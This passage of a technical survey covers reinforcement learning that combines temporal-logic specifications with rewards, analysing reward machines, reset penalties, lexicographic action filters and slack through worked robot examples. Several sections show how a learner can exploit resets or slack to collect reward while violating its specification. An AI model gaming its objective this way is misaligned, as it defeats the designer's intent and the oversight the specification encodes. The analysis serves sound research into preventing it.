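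Whether this fulfils the designer's intent depends on what the inspections are for. A maintenance schedule that lengthens the interval after every clean result deliberately does much the same thing. But if parts wear out at a constant rate, both robots will eventually work with broken parts. In that case, the designer wanted inspections at a certain rate, which GF a does not express.

A policy with finite memory keeps the inspection rate constant, but the tolerance for lost reward determines that rate. A tolerance of 0.01 allows an inspection every 200 steps, and 0.001 allows one every 2,000. A designer who tightens the tolerance therefore gets fewer inspections, even though it looks like a setting for numerical accuracy.

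As in the letters example, a deadline in the specification would prevent this. If, from some point on, every 200 consecutive steps must include an inspection, the policy with k = 198 is exactly optimal.

### One extra bit

To turn the two objectives into one number, Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine that consists of the automaton for the specification and one extra bit. It works as follows:

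- While the bit is 0, the agent receives the task reward. At each step, the bit flips to 1 with a small probability β.
- While the bit is 1, the agent receives the task reward plus a negative constant c₁. This constant must make even the best step worse than the worst step with the bit at 0.
- An accepting transition sets the bit back to 0.

The agent therefore spends most of its time on the task, but now and then it has to find an accepting transition quickly to stop the penalties. With rewards of 0 and 1, c₁ must be less than −1, and the calculations below use −2.

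The robot stays at the workbench for 1/β steps on average until the bit flips. It then goes to the inspection point and returns, which takes two penalized steps. Not counting the penalties, its average task reward is

(1/β)/(1/β + 2) = 1/(1 + 2β).

With β = 1/198 this is 0.99, the same as for k = 198, except that the lengths of the stays are now random.

The agent also has two resets, which change the reward machine without moving the robot. One returns the automaton to its starting state, and the other sets the bit to 0 without an accepting transition. Both incur a large penalty.

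The resets are there because of the learning algorithm. Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and colleagues published in 2021, keeps a running estimate of the average reward and values each action by how far it raises future rewards above that average. Its convergence proof requires a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability. The product of the environment and the automaton may not be communicating, even if the environment is.

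Kazemi and colleagues show this with (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), which in our example asks the robot to settle permanently at either place. The agent has to guess which place it will be, and the automaton has no transition from one guess to the other. In a single run, an agent that guessed "workbench" could never try the other guess. With the resets, it can return to its starting state, reset the automaton and reach every state of the product from there.

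### First β, then the reset penalty

The resets also let the agent clear the bit at a penalty instead of satisfying the specification. Theorem 5.3 states when the construction prevents this. Let v* be the best average reward available under the lexicographic objective. For every ε > 0, there is a threshold β* such that, for each β below β*, whenever the reset penalty is large enough for that β, every positional policy that maximizes the machine's average reward also maximizes the satisfaction probability and has an average task reward of at least v* − ε. The resulting policies have finite memory.

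The designer must choose β before the penalty because a smaller β requires a larger penalty to deter cheating. Suppose the specification is instead FG a, which requires the robot to eventually stay at the inspection point forever. An obedient robot then earns no task reward. A cheating robot stays at the workbench, earns 1 per step and incurs the reset penalty whenever the bit flips. It does better than the obedient robot unless the penalty exceeds 1/β + 2.

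| β | Steps between flips | Penalty needed here | Penalty from the formula in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 22 | 59 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 202 | 599 |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 2,002 | 5,999 |

With a penalty of 100, the robot obeys the specification at β = 0.05. If the designer then lowers β to 0.005 to get closer to the optimum but forgets to raise the penalty, the robot never goes to the inspection point. It earns 200 between flips and loses 100 at each one, for an average reward of about 0.5. With the original specification GF a, a penalty of about 5 would have been enough for all three values of β, because the robot gives up very little reward to make an inspection.

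The formula in the proof uses only β, c₁ and the largest reward, all of which a designer may know, but it assumes that a policy that keeps resetting does so about as often as the bit flips, which isn't always true. Suppose the specification is still FG a, and a now also holds at the workbench, but at each step there the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping to a spot where a doesn't hold, from which it can return. If the robot keeps working, it will slip infinitely often and violate the specification. Yet nearly every step counts as accepting, and the agent only has to reset the automaton after a slip. With β = 0.05 and a penalty of 100, this policy averages about 0.9 and easily beats staying at the inspection point. The penalty would have to be about 10,000 to rule it out.

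The theorem still holds, because the product has only finitely many positional policies and a large enough penalty rules out every bad one. But that penalty can depend on the smallest transition probabilities, which a model-free learner doesn't know. The threshold β* also depends on features of the environment, namely how much reward separates the best policy from the others and how long the agent takes to find an accepting transition and return. The designer therefore has the same difficulty as with the priority weight f and the continuation parameter ζ.

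### Letting β shrink after training

Theorem 5.4 shows how to remove the remaining loss of ε. The designer trains with a fixed flip probability β and a suitable penalty, keeps the learned policy, and then lowers the flip probability towards 0 while the robot works, using β(i) at step i. The robot's interruptions become rarer and its average task reward rises to v*. This requires unbounded memory, because the robot has to keep track of β(i) as it shrinks.

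The theorem allows any sequence β(i) that tends to 0, but this condition is too weak. With β(i) = 1/2ⁱ, the expected total number of flips is at most 1, so the robot at the workbench would make only finitely many inspections, and with probability 0.29 it would make none. The proof shows that the average reward converges but not that the bit keeps flipping. For the bit to keep flipping, the probabilities β(i) must add up to infinity, as they do for 1/(i + 1) or 1/√(i + 1).

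Both sequences lead to an average of 1, but the first causes about a dozen inspections in a million steps and the second about 2,000. Since the objective ranks them equally, the designer has to choose between them based on what the inspections are for.

### Which environments and specifications qualify

The guarantees require a communicating environment. This excludes the examples of the lobby robot, which can never leave the stairwell once it enters, and the patrol robot, which the wire can permanently disable. An agent that learns in a single run without resets could make such a mistake once and never get to use what it learned.

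The specification must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that some behaviour satisfies it and that any such behaviour still does if we add any finite prefix. An LTL formula φ has this property if it is satisfiable and equivalent to Fφ. Examples are "visit the office at least once", "visit it infinitely often" and "eventually stay there forever". Combining these with "or" also gives an absolute liveness property, as does combining them with "and" unless they contradict each other.

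Absolute liveness is stronger than ordinary liveness, which only requires that no finite beginning rules out success. For example, "start in the office or visit the coffee room at some point" is a liveness property, since a robot can always visit the coffee room later. But a run that starts in the office and never reaches the coffee room satisfies this property, and adding one step in the hall at the beginning would make the run violate it, so the property is not absolutely live.

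"Never enter danger" does not qualify, because one wrong step violates it permanently. Kazemi and colleagues point out that any specification φ has a counterpart Fφ that does qualify. For safety this is FG¬danger, which requires the robot to eventually stop entering danger but permits any finite number of accidents before then. That may be acceptable if danger means a wet floor, but not if one accident can kill somebody.

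Under these two conditions, the best satisfaction probability P* is always 0 or 1. If some policy succeeds with positive probability, the product contains an accepting end component, and in a communicating environment the agent can reach it with probability 1. Intermediate values, such as the 0.9 in the lobby example or the 0.75 for safety on the 4×7 grid, therefore cannot occur. If P* is 0, all policies tie on the specification and the agent maximizes the task reward. That reward may be high, so a designer cannot tell from it that the specification is impossible to satisfy.

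The environment may also be weakly communicating, meaning it has additional states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. In that case, any run that satisfies the specification must also still satisfy it after any finite beginning is removed. "Visit the office infinitely often" meets this condition, but "visit it at least once" does not, because the only visit may be in the removed part.

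Average-reward learning doesn't need these restrictions when there is a single specification and no task reward. Le and colleagues translate every omega-regular specification into an average reward, for any finite environment. Their example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once shows why the reward needs memory. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then circles elsewhere forever gets the same average reward as a car that circles without ever visiting. Their translation would be hard to combine with a task reward, however, because it rewards a fixed plan and so leaves no choices for the task reward to influence.

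### Seven small tests

Kazemi and colleagues report seven tests of the lexicographic reduction, although the opening of their experiments section mentions only the reduction for a single specification. They did not reset the environment during training, and in all seven tests the learned policy satisfied the specification with probability 1.

| Case | States | States in product | Average reward | Best possible | Reset penalty |
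|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | 2 | 8 | 0.999 | 1 | 100 |
| Vessels | 24 | 576 | −0.100 | 0 | 50 |
| 4×4 grid, c4 | 16 | 512 | 0.004 | 0 | 50 |
| 4×4 grid, c2 | 16 | 256 | 0.002 | 0 | 50 |
| 5×5 grid, c4 | 25 | 800 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| 5×5 grid, c2 | 25 | 400 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| 4×7 grid | 28 | 896 | 0.000 | 0 | 100 |

Rewards and learning times are averages over five runs, and learning took less than two seconds in every case. Two of the grid rewards are slightly above the stated optimum of 0, so they are presumably estimates from finite runs. The article doesn't describe the specifications or rewards of the last six cases, so it is hard to judge how strongly the two objectives conflict in them.

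The robot's average reward of 0.999 in the two-state example is puzzling, because the article's default β of 0.05 should give 20/22, or about 0.91. An average of 0.999 would require a β of about 0.0005 or a β that shrinks after training, and the article mentions neither for this test.

These tests show that the construction can work in small environments with hand-tuned parameters. The tests don't compare it with other methods or show how it behaves when β or the penalty is badly chosen.

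The tests with a single specification are more extensive. Kazemi and colleagues compared their reduction with two earlier ones that use discounting, including Hahn and colleagues' ζ translation. For each method and example, they drew 200 random parameter combinations and trained for 10 million steps without resets. The new method succeeded with some combinations on every example, while the earlier methods failed with every combination on many examples. This supports the argument for resetting the automaton, although the earlier methods were designed for training in episodes.

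The advantage mostly disappeared when the earlier methods could use episodes and all parameters were tuned by hand. The new method was the fastest on three of ten models and the slowest on three. On the largest product, with 15,426 states, it took 6.1 seconds, while the other two methods took 3.9 and 2.3 seconds.

### What an agent can guarantee if it knows more

In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) maximized the average reward, or mean payoff, under a specification that must hold with probability 1. Kazemi and colleagues later studied a lexicographic objective that combines an omega-regular specification with an average reward, which is the same problem whenever P* is 1. Their statement that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to consider such an objective is therefore true only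 in a narrower sense. Their article doesn't cite the 2018 paper, though it does cite a related one from 2020. Its contribution is a model-free method, which Křetínský and colleagues had named as a goal for future work.

Their own agent builds a model. It doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities at the start, but it knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities. So it can work out in advance which states still allow it to satisfy the specification, and never enter any others. It therefore satisfies the specification while it is still learning, even if the specification includes "never enter danger".

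In a setting like the workbench, their agent first tries its actions often enough to estimate the probabilities. It then alternates forever between following the highest-reward policy for a long, fixed number of steps and briefly doing what the specification requires. For an environment that is a single end component, they prove that such a finite-memory policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and, with probability at least 1 − γ, comes within ε of the best average reward. The designer can make ε and γ arbitrarily small, but their bound on the amount of exploration grows exponentially with the number of states.

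They also find that unbounded memory helps when the agent can keep visiting every state and still satisfy the specification, as with GF a. The agent then never has to stop learning, so it can reach the best average reward exactly, with probability 1. With a specification like FG a, the agent may have to settle in one part of the environment after a finite amount of learning. It may choose the wrong part, so even unbounded memory doesn't improve on ε and γ.

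A stricter requirement is that every possible run satisfies the specification, including runs with probability 0, such as a fair coin landing tails forever. To meet it, the agent pursues reward in longer and longer stretches, and if the state it needs fails to appear during one of them, it switches permanently to a policy that is certain to satisfy the specification. If the state appears in each attempt with probability 1/2, and the agent allows 10 attempts in the first stretch, 11 in the second, and so on, the chance that it ever switches is less than 0.2 percent.

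If the specification only requires safety, the agent can remove the unsafe actions and then run any ordinary learner. Křetínský and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for general specifications, and that replacing a general specification with a stricter safety condition can lower the reward by an arbitrary amount. For instance, if the robot at the workbench could only take actions that guarantee an inspection every 4 steps, its average reward could not exceed 0.5.

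Raskin and Tsai (2024), in *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments*, use samples instead of assuming that the possible transitions are known. Their environment must be oblivious, meaning the system's outputs don't affect it, as with a weather station. The method takes recorded input sequences and finds the outputs that would have earned the most reward on them, using only outputs after which the system can still satisfy an LTL formula whatever inputs follow. It then generalizes these examples to a finite-state machine that satisfies the formula for every input sequence, including those not in the samples.

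Finding the best outputs for the samples is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm solves it in general. The difficulty comes from combining the formula with the reward, since satisfying the formula alone or maximizing the reward alone would be easy at this stage.

In Raskin and Tsai's case study, the formula requires a system to sound an alarm whenever the temperature is at or below zero and keep it on until the temperature has been above zero for two consecutive steps. The system should also warn of frost in advance, and it loses 1 point for a false warning or for an alarm without a prior warning. From 100 samples of six steps each, the method produced a machine with 20 states. The finished machine lost 0.071 points per step in the long run, about 70 percent more than the 0.042 lost by the best outputs on the samples, though Raskin and Tsai call the results reasonably close. They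 don't report the best possible long-run result, so it's unclear how much of the loss a better machine could have avoided.

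## Ranking by filtering actions: safety, then the task, then control quality

Křetínský and colleagues' agent could discard unsafe actions before it started learning because the possible transitions were known. A model-free learner lacks this information, but it can learn which actions to discard. It keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the highest estimated value for the top objective, compares those on the next objective, and so on. Because it never adds the objectives together, the designer doesn't need to choose a priority weight, and rescaling the reward cannot change the ranking.

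Suppose a robot can choose among three actions. The best policies starting with these actions are safe with probabilities 1, 1 and 0.9, and complete the task with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 1, respectively. The safety filter removes the third action, then the task filter removes the first. The robot takes the second action, regardless of the reward the others offer.

Estimates contain noise, so two equally good actions almost never get exactly the same score. The learner therefore keeps every action that scores within a small margin, called the slack, of the best. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which concerns agents that should follow norms, gives an example with a slack of 0.3. The best action scores 0 on the top objective, two actions score at least −0.3, and the learner chooses between those two by reward.

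### Three value estimates

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, rank a safety specification first, a general LTL specification of the task second, and a discounted reward for control quality, such as low energy use, third. The environment runs alongside one automaton for safety and one for the task.

Both specifications need a translation into rewards. For safety, the agent receives a small reward r at every step until it violates the specification, with a discount factor of 1 − r. A run that stays safe forever is worth

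r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1,

and a run that becomes unsafe after a fixed number of steps is worth almost nothing when r is small. The best achievable value therefore approaches the best safety probability as r approaches 0.

For the task, the agent receives a reward of r in accepting states, again with a discount factor of 1 − r. In all other states the reward is zero and the discount factor is 1 − r², which is much closer to 1. With r = 0.01, a step without acceptance reduces the remaining value by only 0.01 percent. The policy from the start that is certain to accept every ten steps is then worth about 0.92, while the riskier one is worth only 0.5.

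During training, the agent chooses each action as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, it explores by taking any action at random.
2. Otherwise, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within the safety slack of the best.
3. Among these, it keeps the actions whose task value is within the task slack of the best.
4. With a small probability v, it takes one of the remaining actions at random. Otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated reward.

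Bozkurt and colleagues use Q-learning to estimate the two specification values. For the reward, they use SARSA, a related algorithm that estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random actions.

Their theorem covers every finite environment. If r, the two slacks and v are small enough, and the learning rate and ε shrink in the usual way, the learner converges to a policy with the best safety probability. Among the policies that reach that probability, it has the best task probability, and its reward is as close to the supremum as the designer likes. How small r, the slacks and v must be depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know.

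### Why a filter is enough for safety but not for the task

Filters work well for safety, where avoiding mistakes is enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) defines a shield as a safety filter built in advance from an abstract model of the environment. The shield blocks an action only if, according to that model, the environment could then force a violation.

Filtering actions by satisfaction probability does not ensure that the agent keeps doing a task that must recur forever. In the letters example, where *a* earns the reward and *b* must recur forever, neither letter lowers that probability, so the filter lets the agent write *a* forever.

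When the satisfaction score is discounted, delay lowers it. If the agent scores 0.001 for each *b* and the discount factor is 0.999, writing *b* forever is worth 1. Writing one *a* first lowers that to 0.999, a loss of 0.001.

| Score used by the filter | Slack | Letters that pass | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | Any | *a* and *b* | Writes *a* forever and violates the specification |
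| Discounted satisfaction | 0 | *b* | Writes *b* forever and earns no reward |
| Discounted satisfaction | 0.002 | *a* and *b* | Writes *a* forever and violates the specification |

At each step, the filter compares writing *a* once and then *b* forever with writing only *b*. With a slack of 0.002, it allows the *a* because the loss is within the slack. It doesn't count losses from earlier steps, so it allows every *a*, even though a hundred of them lower the discounted score by 0.095 and a thousand lower it by 0.63.

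The algorithm of Bozkurt and colleagues is in the same position as the last row, since in their experiment a step without acceptance loses about 0.0001, while the final task slack is 0.05. They acknowledge in their proof that the filter is necessary but not sufficient for the task, and the random actions in step 4 make up for this. With v = 0.05, the agent writes *b* with probability 0.025 at each step, or once every 40 steps on average. It therefore satisfies the specification with probability 1 and still earns a discounted reward of 97.5, compared with the supremum of 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. It also avoids the long initial delay of Hahn and colleagues' two-phase method and never stops collecting reward.

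But a robot that relies on random actions can take a very long time to reach an accepting cell. Suppose it has two permitted actions in each cell, one towards an accepting cell and one back towards the reward, and it moves towards the accepting cell only by chance. The satisfaction probability is 1 whether that cell is three or five steps away, but the robot needs about 64,000 steps on average to get there from three steps away and nearly 100 million from five, or about three years at one step per second.

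*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) adds a shield to policies that have already been trained. The shield needs to be given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. It works out which choices the agent must keep making to satisfy the specification, and shifts the policy's action probabilities towards them. An enforcement parameter sets the size of the shift, and the user can raise it while the agent is running, for example when a robot's battery is low. If the parameter is small enough, the reward stays as close as desired to what the policy would earn without the shield, provided that the agent can get from any state where the specification is still achievable to any other such state.

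### A grid with two ways across

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 5 rows and 6 columns. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Its task is to reach the right part of the grid, eventually stay there, and keep visiting a cell labelled *b*. It earns a reward of 1 in a different cell in the corner. The safety specification forbids being in a cell labelled *d* at two consecutive steps.

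One way across leads through *d*, where the robot fails to leave at the next step with probability 0.2. The other leads through a gap two cells long between traps, which the robot gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Route | Safety | Task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *d* | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Through the gap | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The robot learned to take the gap. Training took 131,072 episodes of 1,024 steps, or about 134 million steps, for a product with at most 270 states. Once the robot reaches the rewarding corner, its policy has an expected discounted reward of about 85, compared with a maximum of 88. The loss of about 3 percent comes from the random actions that take the robot to *b*.

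The values for the task must assume that the robot will also obey the safety filter later. *gTLO* (2022), which uses neural networks for a similar filter, also points out that standard updates assume the next action will be the best one for the current objective alone. Bozkurt and colleagues' lemma includes this restriction to safe actions, but their pseudocode, as printed, takes the maximum over all actions. If someone implemented it literally, the task filter would keep the robot out of the gap because the route through *d* has a higher task value, and the safety filter would keep it out of *d*, so the robot would never get across. Since the learned policy does use the gap, their program presumably includes the restriction.

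Bozkurt and colleagues also report, without explaining why, that the robot learned to discard moving up and down in the cell next to *d*. Under the reported settings, the filter should keep these actions. With either action, the robot slips into *d* with probability 0.1 and then fails to leave with probability 0.2, so the risk is 0.02, below the final safety slack of 0.05. Bozkurt and colleagues describe only this one grid and give no success rate over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how sensitive the method is to its settings.

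### Must safety come first?

Bozkurt and colleagues say it is crucial to treat safety as a separate objective. A robot that maximized the probability of satisfying both specifications would go through *d* and be unsafe one time in five. Ranking safety first raises the probability of staying safe by 0.2 and lowers the probability of satisfying the task by 0.36. A weighted sum with weight 1 on the task would lead to the same choice only if the weight on safety were above 1.8.

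Hahn and colleagues present their method as more flexible because it doesn't require safety to rank above other goals. The robot in the lobby could meet its combined specification with probability 0.9, but if avoiding the stairwell becomes a separate top objective, it never crosses the waxed floor and its task probability falls to 0. Staying off the floor is the right decision if the robot could fall on someone, but it makes no sense if the only harm is that a robot in the stairwell can't deliver coffee, because a robot that never crosses the floor can't deliver it either.

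Reversing the order of the filters would not solve this. On the 4×4 grid, the robot can patrol forever with probability 1, but only if it eventually enters a dangerous field. With patrol ranked first, a filter on satisfaction probability would keep every action, since the robot can always start patrolling later. The safety filter would then remove every action that risks danger. None of the remaining actions leads to a full patrol, so the robot would never patrol, even if it chose among them at random. Putting safety first is therefore partly a technical requirement of filtering. Hahn and colleagues' reward avoids the problem because the agent is rewarded for the patrol only after making progress on it.

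### The general algorithms

Filters for ranked numerical rewards are older than those for temporal logic. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) traces them to a 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues, and their combination with Q-learning to Vamplew and colleagues in 2011. The designer sets a threshold, a value that counts as good enough, for each objective except the last, which requires knowing roughly what values are achievable. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used neural networks in such a method and warned that it suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections in the policy. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the thresholds also invalidate the Bellman optimality equation, which Q-learning's guarantees depend on.

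Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measure each objective from its best achievable value instead. They start with the set Π₀ of all policies and define

Πᵢ = { π in Πᵢ₋₁ : Jᵢ(π) ≥ max Jᵢ − εᵢ },

where Jᵢ is the i-th objective, the maximum is over Πᵢ₋₁, and εᵢ is the tolerated loss. Each set is contained in the one before it. If every εᵢ is 0, the last set contains exactly the lexicographically optimal policies.

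Their value-based algorithm filters actions in each state, with a slack τ. When it updates an estimate, it considers only those next actions that pass the filters for all higher objectives. Skalse and colleagues prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.
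- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
- The slack is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions in the same state.

The last condition presumably refers only to nonzero differences. Two equally good actions differ by 0, so a literal reading would rule out ties, and lower objectives only matter when actions tie. Even with the nonzero reading, the designer generally can't know the limit in advance, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

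The discounting condition excludes endless tasks scored by their undiscounted satisfaction probability. With the discounted score for the letters, the slack has to be below 0.001, so the agent writes only *b*. This is correct for two discounted rewards, but it isn't what a designer who asked for infinitely many *b*'s wants. The algorithm has no equivalent of Bozkurt and colleagues' random actions because it is meant to rank rewards rather than specifications.

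### How slack accumulates

For a larger slack, Skalse and colleagues prove that the long-run loss on the top objective is at most

τ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Their example has a single state and two actions that pay τ and 0. An agent that takes the worse action at every step loses τ + γτ + γ²τ + …, which is exactly the bound. With γ = 0.99, the total can be 100 times the slack. For the letters, a slack of 0.001 and γ = 0.999 give a bound of 1. An agent that always writes *a* loses exactly that much, which is everything it could have scored on the specification.

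The same bound holds for the second objective, but there is no bound for the third. Slack on the higher-ranked objectives can admit an action that a strict ranking would exclude, and that action may be arbitrarily bad for the lower-ranked ones.

Real risks accumulate in the same way. Suppose the patrol robot's wire works loose after every round and each repair has a failure risk of 1/100. A filter with a slack of 0.05 allows each repair, because the risk is calculated as if the robot will take the safe route afterwards. But repairing the wire again after every round earns more reward, so the robot keeps doing it and has an even chance of breaking down within 69 rounds.

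Skalse and colleagues expect that a slack that shrinks slowly to 0 will work in practice. If it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, noise can exclude one of two equally good actions. They also suggest making the slack proportional to the best value, which helps when the designer doesn't know the scale of the reward. But if the top objective is to minimize accidents and the robot can avoid them completely, the best value is 0, so a proportional slack is also 0.

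The policy-based algorithm avoids repeated slack by applying it to the value of the whole policy. It maximizes each objective while keeping every higher-priority one within τ of the level it has reached. It does this with a weighted sum whose weights rise automatically when a higher-priority objective falls too low. Different learning speeds let the higher-priority objectives settle first.

For the letters, a policy is a probability x of writing *b* at each step. Under the simple discounted score, such a policy is worth x, so a total slack of 0.05 requires x = 0.95 and leaves a reward of only 5 out of 100. Bozkurt and colleagues' translation with two discount factors does much better. With it, the policy is worth

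x / (x + r(1 − x)).

For r = 0.01, the same slack allows x = 0.16 and a reward of 84. For r = 0.001, it allows x = 0.019 and a reward of 98. Both policies satisfy the specification with probability 1. However, neither paper tests this combination. In Skalse and colleagues' algorithm, the slack shrinks to 0 during training, which would raise x back to 1, so a designer would have to keep the slack fixed.

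The policy-based version has the same convergence guarantees as the algorithm it builds on. With A2C, a standard method for improving a policy step by step, it reaches a local lexicographic optimum if the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy and some other conditions hold. With PPO, a more stable method of the same type, it approaches a global optimum as the neural networks become infinitely wide.

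### Results with neural networks

Skalse and colleagues first measured training time in random environments with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and found that it grew more slowly than the number of rewards. They then compared three of their algorithms, LDQN, LA2C and LPPO, with three methods for constrained learning. LDQN filters actions using values from a neural network, and LA2C and LPPO are the policy-based versions. All six methods had to minimize a cost first and then maximize a reward, with ten runs in each environment.

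In CartSafe, a cart should raise a pole without leaving a safe region. All three lexicographic algorithms learned to be fairly safe, and LDQN earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignored safety. But LDQN's cart sometimes left the safe region, while the LA2C and LPPO carts stayed inside and earned less. A cart can earn high reward without leaving the region, so none of the three algorithms reliably found the lexicographic optimum.

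GridNav rewards an agent for reaching a goal quickly and penalizes it for entering unsafe squares. At each step, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.1. LDQN was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no reward, since it mostly stayed near the start. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward but were less safe. LDQN did best by the stated objective, though few designers would choose an agent that behaves this way.

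The third environment is a busy intersection, where a car gets a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. No algorithm had noticeably fewer collisions than a random driver, but the ranked learners still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That is reasonable if the car has to drive, but a designer who puts safety first may well prefer a car that stays out of the intersection.

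The slack was 5 percent of the best value in GridNav and the intersection, and 0.1 percent in CartSafe. In a separate CartSafe test, Skalse and colleagues varied the slack from 0 to 1 and found that performance changed fairly gradually. As with the grid robots, their guarantees don't cover safety during training.

More recent work tries to avoid both the slack and enumerating actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *LPPG-RL* uses a projection that takes the direction of change that would improve a lower objective and removes any part that would harm a higher one. If the top objective improves in the direction (1, 0) and the second in the direction (−1, 1), the policy moves in the direction (0, 1). When no useful direction remains, the algorithm drops the lowest objective and tries again. Training also alternates at random between the full list and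 shorter lists of top objectives, so that the lower objectives don't stall progress on the higher ones.

In tests on two-dimensional navigation, the algorithm achieved better and more stable results than LPPO and another recent method for continuous actions. In the letters example, however, the directions for *b* and for the reward are exactly opposed, so the algorithm would ignore the reward and learn to write only *b*, as a filter without slack would.

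Theory for simpler problems supports separating the objectives. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies repeated choices that don't affect later states. With lexicographic filtering, the bound on the total shortfall in the top objective doesn't depend on how strongly the objectives trade off against each other, unlike the bound for a weighted-sum baseline.

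A reward described as lexicographic doesn't necessarily enforce a ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to develop scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary criteria, each worth 0 or 1. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise it counts all nine. According to the paper, this rule is meant to encourage progress early in training, but it can also reward the model for failing primary criteria. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7 points, while one that meets all nine gets 5.

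### The argument over strict priority

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that a strict ranking assumes an infinitesimal gain on the first objective is worth more than a large gain on the second. Suppose a patrol robot can reduce its risk of breaking down from one in a million to one in two million by moving at a tenth of its normal speed. A strict ranking requires it to slow down. But it would take about 24 million test runs at each speed before the expected difference in breakdowns reached two standard errors. With fewer runs, either speed could easily look safer because of noise, and the robot might slow down for no benefit.

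How much the reward affects the choice of policy depends on how often policies tie on satisfaction probability in the given environment. At the workbench, the robot can postpone an inspection for any finite time without lowering its satisfaction probability, so many policies tie and the reward determines which is chosen. In an environment where every movement carries a slightly different risk of permanent failure, exact ties are rare, so the reward rarely affects the choice.

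Slack lets the reward influence the choice of action again, but it also lets the agent trade safety for reward, which the ranking was meant to prevent. Even the smallest gain in reward justifies a loss of safety up to the limit of the slack, but no gain justifies a larger loss. A weighted sum is more consistent because it trades safety for reward at a constant rate.

Slack can also make comparisons circular. For example, three policies might have safety probabilities of 0.990, 0.983 and 0.976 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With a slack of 0.01, the second beats the first because it has a higher reward and is only 0.007 less safe. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because the difference in safety is 0.014, which exceeds the slack. Skalse and colleagues' nested sets avoid this circularity by comparing every policy with the safest one. A filter on individual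 actions doesn't, because it measures each loss in safety from the state the previous actions led to.

Strict priority still has a practical advantage when the designer doesn't know what is achievable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a policy to be as safe as possible but can't say in advance how safe that is, which a ranking doesn't require. A small total slack preserves most of this advantage. It is also easier to justify than a weight, because the designer can state it as an acceptable loss of probability without deciding how much reward would offset a given harm.

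Enforcing such a limit one action at a time is much harder. If the designer accepts a total loss of 0.001 and the robot makes 10,000 risky choices, the slack for each choice is at most about 0.0000001. A learner that estimates values from experience is unlikely to be that accurate, so the limit should apply to the policy as a whole.

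## Policy optimization under logical constraints: sample guarantees and neural networks

Voloshin and colleagues' algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), looks for the lowest-cost policy among those most likely to satisfy a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula. With high probability, it returns a policy whose satisfaction probability and cost are each within a chosen tolerance of that policy's. This guarantee requires a finite environment, which the algorithm models from samples. Shah and colleagues pursue the same objective with neural networks in continuous environments, where no comparable guarantee is available.

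### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

LCP works with costs instead of rewards and splits a run into two parts. Until the agent settles into its long-run behaviour, the algorithm adds up all costs, giving a total C. After that the total would grow forever, so it uses the average cost per step, g. Among the policies with the best satisfaction probability, it minimizes

C + b·g,

where the designer chooses the factor b. Suppose one patrol area costs 20 units of energy to reach and 2 per step to patrol, while another costs 50 to reach and 0.5 per step. With b = 10 the nearer area wins, by 40 to 55. With b = 100 the farther one wins, by 100 to 220. A large enough b always leads to the lowest average cost, but how large it must be depends on the environment.

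Both C and g count only the runs that satisfy the formula. If the lobby robot slides into the stairwell and drains its battery there, the objective doesn't include that energy. A designer who cares how badly a failed run goes must express that in the formula.

The basic algorithm also requires every cost to be positive. Waiting in the lobby then always adds to the total cost, so the robot has no reason to postpone its crossing. But this requirement excludes the original version of the example, in which the robot earned a reward for waiting, because that reward would be a negative cost.

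### Building the model

LCP needs a simulator that can start from any state and action, so that it can sample the waxed floor again after the robot has fallen. Like Křetínský and colleagues' agent, it also needs a lower bound β on every nonzero transition probability to rule out rare slips.

The algorithm first samples every action in every state often enough to see all possible transitions. Knowing which transitions are possible is enough to find the largest end components of the product, and the algorithm keeps those that contain an accepting state.

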